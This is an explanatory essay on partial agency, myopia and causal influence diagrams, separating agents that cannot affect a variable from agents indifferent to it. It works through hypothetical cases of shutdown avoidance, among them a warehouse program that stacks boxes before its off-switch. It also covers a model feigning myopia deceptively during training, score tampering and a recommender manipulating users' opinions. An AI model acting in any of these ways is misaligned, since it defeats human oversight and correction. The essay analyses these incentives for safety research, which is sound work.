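# Agents that cannot act on part of the world and agents that do not care about it

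## What it means for an agent to ignore part of the world

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions by the results it expects from them. A commuter choosing a road to work is an agent, and researchers also use the word for chess programs, companies and robots. No agent attends to everything. An agent may ignore some feature of the world because it cannot affect that feature or because it does not care about it, and an observer often cannot tell which until the agent gains a new ability. The difference matters to people who work on keeping AI systems under human control, because they want a system to leave certain things alone, such as its own off-switch, and it could do so for either reason.

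A variable is any feature of the world that can take different values, such as whether the bridge is open. The commuter's world model is whatever she uses to predict the results of her actions, here a mental map of the town and a rough sense of when each road fills up. Her objective, or utility function, is how she ranks outcomes, say by how early she reaches her desk and how pleasant the drive was. When researchers write that an agent "wants" or "cares about" something, they mean that its objective depends on that thing, not necessarily that the agent has feelings.

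A channel of influence is a path by which an agent's choice changes a variable. If a commuter takes the river road to work, its length changes her arrival time. She also adds a car to the queue there, and drivers who see the queue may go another way tomorrow. This is another channel, though she probably never thinks about it. Her concern for the view from the bridge is terminal, meaning that she likes the view for itself. Her concern for petrol is instrumental, since she needs it only to get to work.

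A driver ignores the timing of the traffic lights because she cannot change it, although it matters to her. She ignores the colour of the lorry in front because nothing she wants depends on it. If she were given a remote control for the lights, she would be tempted to use it, but she would not bother to use a device that repaints lorries.

### Demski's partial agency

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) named the general phenomenon. Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted it on the forum LessWrong as the first part of a sequence of the same name, which set out to analyse his own concept of agency. A partial agent optimises (searches for the highest-scoring option) through some channels of influence and ignores others that would also raise the score. A full agent uses every available channel. Demski thought that he and two colleagues had been describing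 the same thing in different words, and he presented their descriptions together.

In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Evan Hubinger calls an agent myopic if it considers only how best to answer the question in front of it and ignores long-term consequences. Demski illustrates myopia with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose a programmer trains a player over many rounds but rewards each round separately. The player learns whatever earns the most reward within a single round. It could do better over the whole run by going straight more often than a single round justifies, because opponents who know its habits would start to swerve, but the training doesn't reward that.

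Scott Garrabrant spoke of stop-gradients. To train a neural network, a programmer computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would change its score. The programmer can also block this calculation along a chosen path, so that influence running along that path never shapes the network. Demski found the same structure in the Nash equilibrium of game theory, where each player's strategy is the best reply to the strategies of the others. He wrote it as

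$$a^* = \arg\max_a f(a, a^*)$$

Here $a^*$ is the player's strategy and $f$ is the payoff. The strategy enters $f$ twice. The first argument represents the direct effects of the player's moves, and the second represents how other players, who know the strategy, adapt to it. The player maximises over the first argument and treats the second as fixed, even though both are the same strategy.

Demski's own term, directionality, concerns belief. When a forecaster predicts rain and the day stays dry, one could in principle close the gap by changing either the forecast or the weather, and forecasters change the forecast. Demski described this as optimising for accuracy "only in one direction". He argued that ordinary training of predictive models tends to produce the same behaviour, because it rewards each answer for its own accuracy and not for making later questions easier. Hubinger had used a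 closely related example, observing that an agent with preferences about the world will change its world model to match the world but has no reason to change the world to match the model.

Demski's list also includes cases that look less alike. An agent that discounts the future steeply is partial compared with a patient one, which can exploit it through a series of trades. An "updateful" agent, which takes what it has learnt as settled, is partial compared with an "updateless" one, which follows the policy that looked best before the facts came in. An agent using causal decision theory counts only what its action brings about, so it recognises fewer channels than one using evidential decision theory, which also counts what the action is evidence for. The list also includes an agent that changes the world to suit its values but does not change its values to suit the world, and corrigibility,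 the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or turn it off. Demski's examples of corrigibility are respecting an off button and not manipulating the humans in charge.

Demski's examples of partial agents are mixed, and he knew it. He opened the post with a warning about "very rough intuitions" and wrote near the end that the concept was probably confused. He conceded that it might be odd to call a myopic agent partial, since it merely has a time preference. The updateful agent, as he describes it, fails to use some channels to get what it wants, because it already knows certain facts and cannot imagine them being different. So "partial" covers both the updateful agent, which falls short of its own objective, and the myopic agent, which may be serving its objective perfectly well.

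Demski was more interested in why partial agents exist at all. Evolution, markets and machine learning all select for whatever scores well on some measure, and an agent that uses every channel ought to score at least as well as one that uses only a few. Somebody might set up a selection process that rewards success only through approved channels, but Demski asked whether such a process would fail to detect the side-channels, and so be unable to stop agents from exploiting them in the long run. "Can't someone always come along and do better via full agency?" he asked. Yet partial agents are everywhere, which he called the partial agency paradox.

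He admitted to a stake in the answer. He noted that researchers who want agents to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma are mostly trying to remove barriers to full agency, while those who want an AI system to let itself be switched off are trying to add some. He had long been in the first group because he expected full agency to win out eventually and saw engineered restraint as a fight against "immense pressure", but by 2019 he was less sure.

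### Shah and Demski on the puzzle

In the discussion under *Partial Agency*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, began his explanation by describing what it would take to produce a full agent. He imagined an algorithm that runs outside the universe. It simulates all of history with the agent acting inside it, computes the reward at the end, improves the agent, and repeats this until the agent is optimal. The resulting agent would not be short-sighted, because the algorithm optimized it over the entire run. It also would not settle for a Nash equilibrium, because it would take into account any beliefs other players formed about it and exploit them.

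No real training process can do this, because every real process is inside the world it would have to simulate. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change, and because she is smaller than it, she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. Shah's point applies Emmy's limitation to training. Any learning process embedded in the world must leave something out, and the agents it produces will be blind or unresponsive to the parts it leaves out.

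He thought the omission often comes from treating each piece of data as an independent sample. A process that learns from separate question-answer pairs cannot represent that one answer might influence the next question. One that learns from short episodes cannot represent that one episode affects later ones, which produces myopia. One that learns from transcripts of single games cannot represent an opponent who changes policy between games.

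Shah was not optimistic about creating incentives for particular kinds of partial agency, because once a model can reason, it can follow the same reasoning he just had. If it is really trying to maximise some simple function of the history of the universe, it should then move towards full agency. He also suspected that the kinds of partiality one could train for would either handicap a powerful system too much or fail to work.

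Demski accepted the picture of full agency but argued that independent samples could not fully explain why agents fall short of it. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis, does not assume independent samples, yet he argued that it still would not learn to manipulate its data. (Shah answered that he had only meant independence as a particularly clean example.) Demski tentatively suggested that selection processes reward partiality by default. Learning requires doing roughly the same thing repeatedly and getting feedback on it, which divides experience into episodes and gives the learner weak incentives at best to influence other episodes. On this view, full agency is what needs explaining. Demski did not know of a training set-up that would reliably produce it, though he did not claim that none could.

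Demski also thought that people sometimes want partiality. People who build a predictor don't want it to learn to make the world more predictable. Even a fuller agent would often want part of itself to work in this one-directional way, so that its beliefs follow the facts. Shah said that accurate belief is an instrumental goal, and that distinguishing instrumental from terminal goals would explain more than distinguishing full from partial agency. Demski agreed that accuracy is instrumental, but replied that this does not explain how the subgoal works or why it runs in one direction.

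I would have expected a reader to say that agents that cannot act on part of the world and agents that do not care about it are less different than they first seem, if not for the clause about reasoning models.

 

Demski claimed only that training can reward partial agency "if the rules of the game remain intact", and he granted that a very intelligent organism can change the rules. Neither man offered experimental evidence. Both reasoned about idealised learners, and Demski mostly considered what happens when training runs to its limit.

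In the same discussion, Hubinger raised a difficulty that bears on both accounts. A full agent can behave myopically during training, either because its objective discounts the future or because it is being deceptive, and training will then select it as readily as a truly myopic agent. He added that the full agent might well be the simpler program, which would make it easier for training to find. Demski had made a related point in the original post, that a selection process indifferent to some channel does not necessarily produce agents indifferent to it.

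That leaves a question about any particular partial agent. Does it ignore a variable because it cannot do otherwise, or because nothing it wants depends on that variable? Shah's prediction turns on the answer. It applies to a model that is trying to maximise something the neglected channel would help with, and such a model has a reason to use the channel as soon as it understands it. A model whose objective does not depend on what the channel affects can follow the same reasoning to the end and find nothing to gain. (There are also agents that understand an influence and have a stake in its result, but whose decision rule leaves it out, as the Nash player's does.)

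### Two programs and an off-switch

Suppose two programs each control a sorting arm in a warehouse. Staff sometimes switch an arm off between parcels, and neither program has ever interfered. The first program ranks outcomes by how many parcels it will have sorted by the end of December. It sorts fewer parcels when the power is off, but its world model contains only parcels and bins, so none of the plans it compares involves the switch. The second program ranks its movements by whether the parcel now in the gripper lands in the right bin, so what the staff do afterwards doesn't affect the ranking.

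The owner now gives both programs a better world model, which covers the staff, the switch and what happens when someone presses it. The yearly program's objective hasn't changed, but it now predicts that it will sort more parcels under plans that happen to leave a stack of boxes in front of the switch. The single-parcel program can make the same predictions, but its ranking doesn't change. The warehouse's records from before the upgrade would have fitted either program equally well.

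*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes the yearly program's incentive in general terms: an AI system cannot achieve its goals once someone shuts it down, which gives it a reason to ignore, avoid or sabotage shutdown requests. It also observes that myopic goals, which reach at most one step ahead, often avoid the problem but reduce performance. The single-parcel program would perform worse in the warehouse for this reason, since it never arranges the belt to make the next parcel easier.

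In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) proposes a test that separates the two programs without waiting for an upgrade. Designers imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If the result would be harmful, then only a lack of knowledge and ability was holding the system back, and he counts that as a bug even if the dangerous situation looks remote. By this standard, the yearly program was defective from its first day. He compares such a bug to rocket code that would crash when four planets align. NASA engineers would fix the code, he says, even if no such alignment were due for a century.

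The single-parcel program does better with regard to the switch, but that is a limited success. In a comment under Hubinger's post, Demski pointed out that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the remaining half second.

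## The difference stated formally

In the warehouse, the yearly program's model had no link between the program's movements and the off-switch, and the single-parcel program's score had no link to the switch. A causal influence diagram shows both gaps as missing arrows. Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams since the 1980s. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used a causal version to work out what an agent would like to observe or control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defined when an agent can influence a variable and would benefit from doing so.

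### Drawing a decision

A causal influence diagram is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, joined by arrows that never form a loop. In the simplest case, one node, $D$, is the agent's decision. One or more nodes, labelled $U$, are utilities, and the agent tries to maximize their expected sum. The remaining nodes are features of the world. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can directly change the second, and an arrow into $D$ means that the agent observes the first variable before choosing. No arrows leave a utility node.

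Everitt, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. He wants the grass green, and he has read the weather forecast and noticed whether the newspaper came. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the weather to the forecast and the grass, from the forecast and the newspaper to his decision, and from his decision to the grass. A directed path is a route that follows the arrows forwards. There is one from his decision to the grass and another from the weather to the grass, but none from his decision to the weather.

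One can't tell from the arrows alone how much anything matters. That requires a rule that determines each variable's value from a random factor and the variables with arrows into it. One can then compute the expected utility of any policy, which is a rule for choosing based on what the agent has observed.

### Value of control

Mr Jones can't change the weather, but he would be glad to. Value of control measures how glad. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues quote an earlier definition, from Shachter and Heckerman, as the most that a decision-maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable. In Definition 15 of *Agent Incentives*, a variable $X$ has positive value of control if

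$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}]$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility under its best policy $\pi$. The right side is its maximum expected utility when it also chooses $g^X$, a new rule for how $X$ gets its value. The difference between the two sides is the value of control.

A diagram allows this gap only if a directed path from $X$ to a utility node remains after deleting the arrows that bring the agent useless information. A path runs from the newspaper through Mr Jones's decision to the grass, but the newspaper's arrival tells him nothing about watering. The arrow from the newspaper to his decision is therefore deleted, and he has no reason to control the newspaper's arrival. He might well want to make the forecast more accurate, because a better forecast would improve his decision.

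Value of control is too broad a guide to an agent's behaviour because it can be positive for variables the agent cannot influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. Resignation therefore has positive value of control, but knowing this tells an analyst nothing about the program's next move. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had made a similar point about people, who may wish that gravity were weaker but can do little about it.

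### Able and willing

The chess program lacks responsiveness, meaning that its decision $D$ cannot change the variable $X$. If no directed path runs from $D$ to $X$, then $X_d$, the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$, equals $X$ for every $d$. The opponent therefore keeps playing regardless of what the program does.

The instrumental control incentive combines responsiveness with a stake in the result. By Definition 17, an agent that has observed $\mathbf{pa}_D$ has such an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some decision $d$ for which

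$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \;\middle|\; \mathbf{pa}_D\right] \neq 0$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the utility the agent gets by acting optimally. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility it would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, but everything else went on as it does under the optimal policy. The incentive exists when the two differ on average. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

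Theorem 18 turns this into a test that needs only the diagram. An instrumental control incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

If there is no path from $D$ to $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$, so replacing $X$ with $X_d$ changes nothing. If there is no path from $X$ to $U$, the replacement may change the value of $X$ but not the utility. The difference is zero in both cases. To prove the converse, take any diagram with a path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$. Let the agent choose 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and fix everything else at zero. The agent does best by choosing 1, which yields a utility of 1. If $X$ took the value it would have had under 0, the utility would fall to 0, so the incentive exists.

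An agent may therefore leave $X$ alone for want of either half of the path. If the first half is missing, so that nothing leads from $D$ to $X$, the cause is incapacity. If the second half is missing, so that nothing leads from $X$ to $U$, the cause is indifference. For a chess program whose only aim is to win, the four combinations look like this:

| Path from $D$ to $X$ | Path from $X$ to $U$ | Result | Example of $X$ |
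|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Instrumental control incentive possible | Whether the opponent loses its queen |
| No | Yes | Incapacity | Whether the opponent resigns at once |
| Yes | No | Indifference | Whether the spectators enjoy the game |
| No | No | Incapacity and indifference | Whether it is raining outside |

A new ability adds a path from $D$ to $X$. If the program found a way to make its opponent resign, resignation would join the queen in the top row, and the program would have a reason to use that ability. If it found a way to make rain, rain would join the spectators, and the program would still have nothing to gain by changing the weather.

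Designers can remove either half of the path. *Agent Incentives* considers a program that chooses which posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and those opinions influence the user's clicks, so the program can gain by shifting opinions. The designers could instead reward it for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The posts would still influence the user, but no path would lead from the changed opinions to the program's utility.

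Everitt, Ortega and colleagues consider a question-answering system that earns a reward when its answers prove correct. If people trust it, it could cause a company's bankruptcy by predicting it. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle addresses this by removing either the system's incentive to influence the world or its ability to do so, depending on a coin tossed after each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the reward is zero whatever happens, so the system has no incentive. On tails, nobody reads the answer and a machine marks it later, so the system has an incentive but cannot influence the world through its answer. The tails case is more fragile because it works only if the answer stays unread.

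### A robot and a shelf

Suppose a robot must choose between two routes through a warehouse. On route A it moves 10 parcels and breaks a shelf. On route B it moves 9 parcels and leaves the shelf intact. The variable $X$ is the state of the shelf.

An indifferent robot counts parcels and nothing else, so it takes route A. A concerned robot also counts parcels but subtracts 5 if the shelf breaks. Its world model is wrong, however. It believes that the shelf will break with probability 0.5 whichever way it goes, so it expects

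$$\text{A: } 10 - 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5 \qquad \text{B: } 9 - 0.5 \times 5 = 6.5$$

A robot that cares about the shelf but doesn't know that its route affects the shelf takes route A and breaks it, just as the indifferent robot does. Its concern is latent, meaning that its objective depends on a variable that it can't yet model or affect.

Now both robots learn the truth. For the concerned robot, route A is worth $10 - 5 = 5$ and route B is worth 9, so it switches to B. The indifferent robot still values the routes at 10 and 9, so it stays on A.

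To find the value of control, suppose that each robot could also set the state of the shelf. The concerned robot would do best to take route A and keep the shelf whole, for a utility of 10.

| Robot | Best without control | Best with control of the shelf | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, before or after learning | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Concerned, before learning | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Concerned, after learning | 9 | 10 | 1 |

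The concerned robot's value of control was highest when it knew least. Once it knows about the routes, it can protect the shelf without a wizard's help by giving up one parcel, so the wizard could then save it only that parcel.

Before learning, Definition 17 gives zero for the concerned robot, where value of control gave 2.5. The robot thinks the shelf is equally likely to break on either route, so its expected utility stays at 7.5 if the shelf responds to B while the parcels respond to A. It therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the shelf, for the same reason that the chess program has none on resignation. After learning, the robot's best choice is B. Its utility would be $9 - 5 = 4$ instead of 9 if the parcels responded to B but the shelf responded to A, so it now has the incentive. For the indifferent robot, the same substitution always gives a utility of 10.

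The concerned robot may keep taking route A even after it learns that the route matters. If it believes that the shelf breaks with probability $p$ on route A and $q$ on route B, it prefers B only when $5(p - q)$ is greater than 1, the value of the extra parcel, so $p - q$ must exceed 0.2. A robot that put the difference at 0.1 would have the full path from decision to shelf to utility in its model, but it would still choose route A and go on breaking shelves.

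### Whose diagram it is

The concerned robot's first choice was right given its beliefs. In the real warehouse the route affects the shelf, but the robot's model had no arrow from the route to the shelf, and an agent acts on its own model. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, noting that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on how things really are.

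Decision theorists have studied agents of this kind without reference to AI. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) models someone who interprets a set of data through her own fixed causal diagram and picks the action that is best according to it. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) doesn't know the true causal model and learns about it by intervening on variables, observing some of the effects and updating her beliefs. The concerned robot is like the first agent while it keeps to its error and like the second once it learns. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove that a person's preferences over interventions can be represented by a causal model, a probability and a utility if they satisfy certain axioms. In these terms, incapacity of the robot's sort is a fault in the causal model, while indifference is a feature of the utility.

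To call an agent indifferent to the shelf, one has to trace the second half of the path, from the shelf to the agent's utility, in the real world rather than in the agent's own model. Suppose that a broken shelf would slow the robot down, so that it moved fewer parcels. If the robot counted only parcels and didn't know this, its model would contain no path from the shelf to its utility, and it would look indifferent. But its objective does depend on the shelf, through the parcels, and it would start to protect shelves once it found out.

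The analyst's diagram can also be wrong. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention a 2014 demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes the game run arbitrary code. A designer who drew a diagram of the game would probably leave out any arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score. The diagram would imply that the agent has no incentive to tamper with the score, but an agent that discovered the trick would have one.

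### Limits of the method

The test in Theorem 18 is more reliable when it rules an incentive out than when it allows one. If the diagram is correct and has no path, the incentive can't exist, but if there is a path, the effects along it may cancel. This would happen if the robot lost 5 points for a broken shelf and an insurer's payment always gave it 5 back. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues accept that their diagrams can overestimate incentives in this way, but they expect this to be rare.

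The test also doesn't measure how strongly an agent cares. A robot that subtracts only half a point for a broken shelf passes it just as the concerned robot does, yet it takes route A even with full knowledge, because 9.5 is more than 9. Value of control is a number, but it is a poor measure of how much an agent cares. Once the robot knows the truth, its value of control equals the penalty for a broken shelf up to a penalty of 1, and stays at 1 for any larger penalty. A robot that subtracts 5 and one that subtracts 500 would both give up one parcel to protect the shelf, and a wizard could save each of them only that parcel.

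Under Definition 17, side effects don't count as incentives. The indifferent robot breaks a shelf on every trip but has no incentive to do so. In the discussion under *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of control incentives, the concept's developers agreed that a variable can lack a control incentive and still be exposed to the agent's influence. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds a separate notion, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence serves the agent's utility or is a by-product.

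The method also assumes an ideally rational agent that reasons causally. An agent that follows evidential decision theory may act on connections that no arrow represents.

Finally, the definitions cover one decision by one agent, whereas a real sorting arm makes thousands of movements among people who react to them. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two workarounds and find neither satisfactory. The first is to hold every other decision fixed, but other agents adapt. For example, an opponent who knows that a player has gained information may become more cautious. The second is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision, but this works only when there is one agent, and it no longer shows which decision the incentive applies to.

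Their example of what can go wrong is a common training arrangement in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the critic's utility depends on how well its scores predict the real reward. No path runs from the state of the world to the actor's utility, so according to the test, the actor has no incentive to control the state. But the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states, so the actor ends up choosing actions as if it were trying to reach those states.

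## Three kinds of incapacity

An agent's model may lack a path from its decision to a variable because the agent cannot change the variable, does not represent it, or cannot work out how its actions affect it.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) draw similar distinctions in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a theory of how people choose as they discover things they had never considered. They start with a set of acts and a set of consequences. A state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give $2^2 = 4$ states. People can then discover a new act, a new consequence, or a new link between an act and a consequence they already know.

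| What the agent lacks | What ends the lack | Historical example | Number of conceivable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A means of affecting the variable | New tools or access | The nuclear chain reaction | $2^2 = 4$ becomes $2^3 = 8$ |
| A representation of the variable | New concepts or data | Syphilis, for Europeans before Columbus | $2^2 = 4$ becomes $3^2 = 9$ |
| A forecast of its own effect | Better planning or forecasting | The spread of yellow fever in Panama | Stays at 4, but fewer seem impossible |

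Karni and Vierø's theory matches the driver's case only loosely, because in the theory a person discovers an act, whereas a driver can know about remote controls for traffic lights and not have one.

### No means

The chess program that can't make its opponent resign lacks only a means of doing so. Before nuclear power, people who wanted cheap electricity or bigger explosions also lacked only a means. Karni and Vierø point out that people knew of both outcomes long before December 1942, when Enrico Fermi created the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction and made a new way to produce them possible.

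An agent in this position may give the variable a good deal of attention. A driver who can't change the traffic lights may still leave home early because of them, and Mr Jones reads the weather forecast before he waters his lawn. They ignore the lights and the weather only in the sense that they don't try to change them.

### No representation

Economists call the lack of a representation unawareness. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) defines it as failing to foresee a possibility. Its example is a man who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations rule out the driveway he has planned. He doesn't know about the regulations, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. The example comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who made this mistake with his own house.

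Unawareness is different from thinking something unlikely. If a man thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of a problem with the driveway, he might call the city to check. If the possibility has never occurred to him, he has no reason to call, even if a mistake would be very expensive.

Such a person is hard to describe formally. Standard models list the possible states of the world and assume that an agent knows whatever is true in all of them. Dekel and colleagues add three conditions. Someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it is true, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. He never knows that he is unaware of that particular event. He is also unaware of being unaware of it.

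Suppose that the man is unaware of the regulations, and consider the statement "he does not know that he is unaware of the regulations". By the second condition, this is true in every state, so the standard assumption implies that he knows it. But by the third condition he is unaware of his own unawareness, so by the first he does not know that he does not know about it, which means that he does not know the statement. This is a contradiction, so he cannot be unaware of the regulations.

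Dekel and colleagues also tried weakening the standard assumption, requiring only that a person who is aware of something knows trivial truths about it, such as that it either is or isn't the case. This doesn't help much, because anyone who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing.

They traced the trouble to using one list of states as both the analyst's description of what might happen and the agent's. The agent's list should be less complete. The regulations don't appear in the states the man considers, so in those states they neither allow nor forbid his driveway. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, built a more general model that allows people to be unaware of things. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the original result. It argues that the theorem doesn't establish that standard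 models exclude unawareness, and that they may be adequate for two of the three notions of awareness it distinguishes.

An agent can also leave itself out of its model. Demski and Garrabrant use Alexei, the video-game player who stands outside his game, to introduce AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each a probability, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant call Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" because both treat the agent and its environment as made of different stuff and interacting only through set channels. AIXI's model of the environment leaves a place for the agent but does not include the agent as an object. In particular, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment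 can overwrite its policy.

More data would be enough for the man with the driveway, since a letter from the city would make him aware of the regulations. It would not solve AIXI's problem, because data can only change how much weight AIXI gives to the environments on its list, and all of those are computable, while AIXI itself is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this to a world that contains a second AIXI. Such a world is not computable either, so the first AIXI never considers it.

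AIXI can still predict well. Demski and Garrabrant point out that its total loss in predictive accuracy relative to any computable predictor stays within a fixed bound, even if the true world isn't among its hypotheses. But good predictions don't guarantee that it has identified the right causes or that it will act well. To represent itself as part of the world, AIXI would need a different class of hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of learning world models that include the learner "naturalized induction" and treat it as unsolved.

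### No forecast

During France's attempt to build the Panama Canal, French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but they didn't know that the bowls helped spread the fever. Karni and Vierø use this as their example of a missing link.

Their theory applies to a simplified version of the doctors' choice. Suppose a doctor thinks the bowls make no difference to the fever. He gives probability 0.8 to the state in which a patient stays well with or without bowls, and 0.2 to the state in which the patient catches the fever either way. He uses the bowls because of the ants. Then he learns about the mosquitoes and gives probability 0.5 to a state he had ruled out, in which the patient catches the fever only if there are bowls.

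Under the rule that Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism, the old probabilities keep their four-to-one ratio and shrink to 0.4 and 0.1. The patient's chance of staying well is now $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$ without bowls and 0.4 with them. The doctor takes the bowls away, though he values his patients' health and dislikes ants as much as before. The rule doesn't determine the new state's probability, so the doctor has to supply the 0.5.

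An agent can also have all the evidence, unlike the doctor, but not have done the calculation. The rules of chess and the position on the board determine whether a pawn move will let the opponent force the loss of the queen ten moves later, but a beginner who knows every rule can't work out the answer. Demski and Garrabrant describe an extreme version, an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but can calculate the consequences only very roughly. Logical uncertainty is their term for doubt about what one's own beliefs imply. An ideal Bayesian reasoner has none, because it already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

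Poor forecasts can look very much like a lack of concern. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study agents who care about the future exactly as much as the present but can't see it clearly. Such an agent imagines a future reward and gets a signal

$$s_t = u_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $u_t$ is the reward's true value, $t$ is how far away it is, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The noise averages zero, and in the main case its variance grows in proportion to the delay, as $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$. The agent also has a prior, a general expectation about rewards of this type, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$. Bayes' rule gives her best estimate:

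$$\mathbb{E}[u_t \mid s_t] = \mu + D(t)(s_t - \mu), \qquad D(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

The noisier the signal, the less she relies on it and the closer her estimate stays to the prior mean. If that mean is zero, her estimate of a reward worth $u_t$ is on average $D(t)u_t$. Someone who saw the reward perfectly but valued it less for being late would compute the same value. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting. Because $D(t)$ has the shape of a hyperbola, their patient agent behaves like the hyperbolic discounters economists use to model impatient people.

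The two diverge when the agent gets better at forecasting. If she averaged ten independent simulations of the same event instead of relying on one, she would cut the variance of the noise to a tenth, and so reduce $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01. The table compares her with a true discounter who forecasts perfectly and whose preference for early rewards happens to follow the first curve.

| Periods until the reward | Weight with $\alpha = 0.1$ | Weight with $\alpha = 0.01$ | True discounter's weight, before and after |
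|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Suppose a patient agent with noisy forecasts and a true discounter can each have a reward worth 6 now or one worth 10 in ten periods. At first, both value the later reward at 5 (on average, for the patient agent) and take the 6. With better forecasts, the patient agent values the later reward at about 9.1 and usually waits, while the true discounter still values it at 5 and takes the 6.

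Before the improvement, choices alone may not reveal the difference. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who assumes that the agent truly discounts the future. When he estimates a discount function from her choices, he recovers $D(t)$, and his model predicts her choice probabilities exactly, though she doesn't discount at all.

Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys doing an abstract task on a computer behaved as if rewards lost 10 per cent of their value every second. The same monkeys showed very little discounting in a foraging task with equivalent timing. A fixed taste for early rewards does not easily explain this difference, since the animals were the same. They also cite studies in which people with higher IQ scores are more patient. That evidence is weaker, because intelligent people might also care more about the future.

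The resemblance to discounting depends on the prior. A distant event's estimated value drifts towards the prior mean, and that need not be zero. If the mean is 1, a reward truly worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is. In another of their examples, a driver sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would cost her 4 and steering around it would cost 2. She expects potholes to cost about 1, with a prior variance of 1, and at that distance the noise has variance 9. So her average estimate of the pothole's value is

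$$-1 + \tfrac{1}{1+9}\,(-4 + 1) = -1.3$$

and she drives into it. She doesn't care any less about her car because the damage lies a few seconds ahead, and with a clearer view she would have braked or steered away.

In a second version of the model, the future consists of $N$ separate components, and the agent thinks of only $n_t$ of them. The weight on the future is then $n_t/N$. This is close to unawareness, since she leaves some components out entirely. But Gabaix and Laibson assume that she could discover the value of every component with enough effort, whereas the man with the driveway could not have done so by thinking harder about the plans he had.

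### What the agent would want

We can't tell from any of these incapacities what an agent would do without it. Gabaix and Laibson model their agents as patient, and the agents care fully about the future even while their choices suggest otherwise. This concern is latent, as was the French doctors' concern about standing water. The doctors had no particular feelings about water in bowls, but they wanted their patients to live, and the water affected whether they did.

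Ignorance can hide indifference just as well. Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. She already cared about her patients, so she would presumably have cared a great deal about the disease if someone had described it to her. She was equally unaware of the name people would later give it, but she would probably have had no reason to care about the name.

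An agent may also have no settled attitude to something it has never conceived of. Karni and Vierø assume that discoveries don't change how a person ranks gambles over outcomes she already knew. From this and their other axioms, they prove that her new utility function agrees with the old one on every familiar outcome. But the old function doesn't determine the value of a new outcome. Columbus could prefer reaching India to turning back without having any view about finding a new continent. Karni and Vierø (2016) later modelled people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine and who assign a utility to such discoveries in advance. Even these people have an attitude only to the unknown in general, not to the particular thing they will find.

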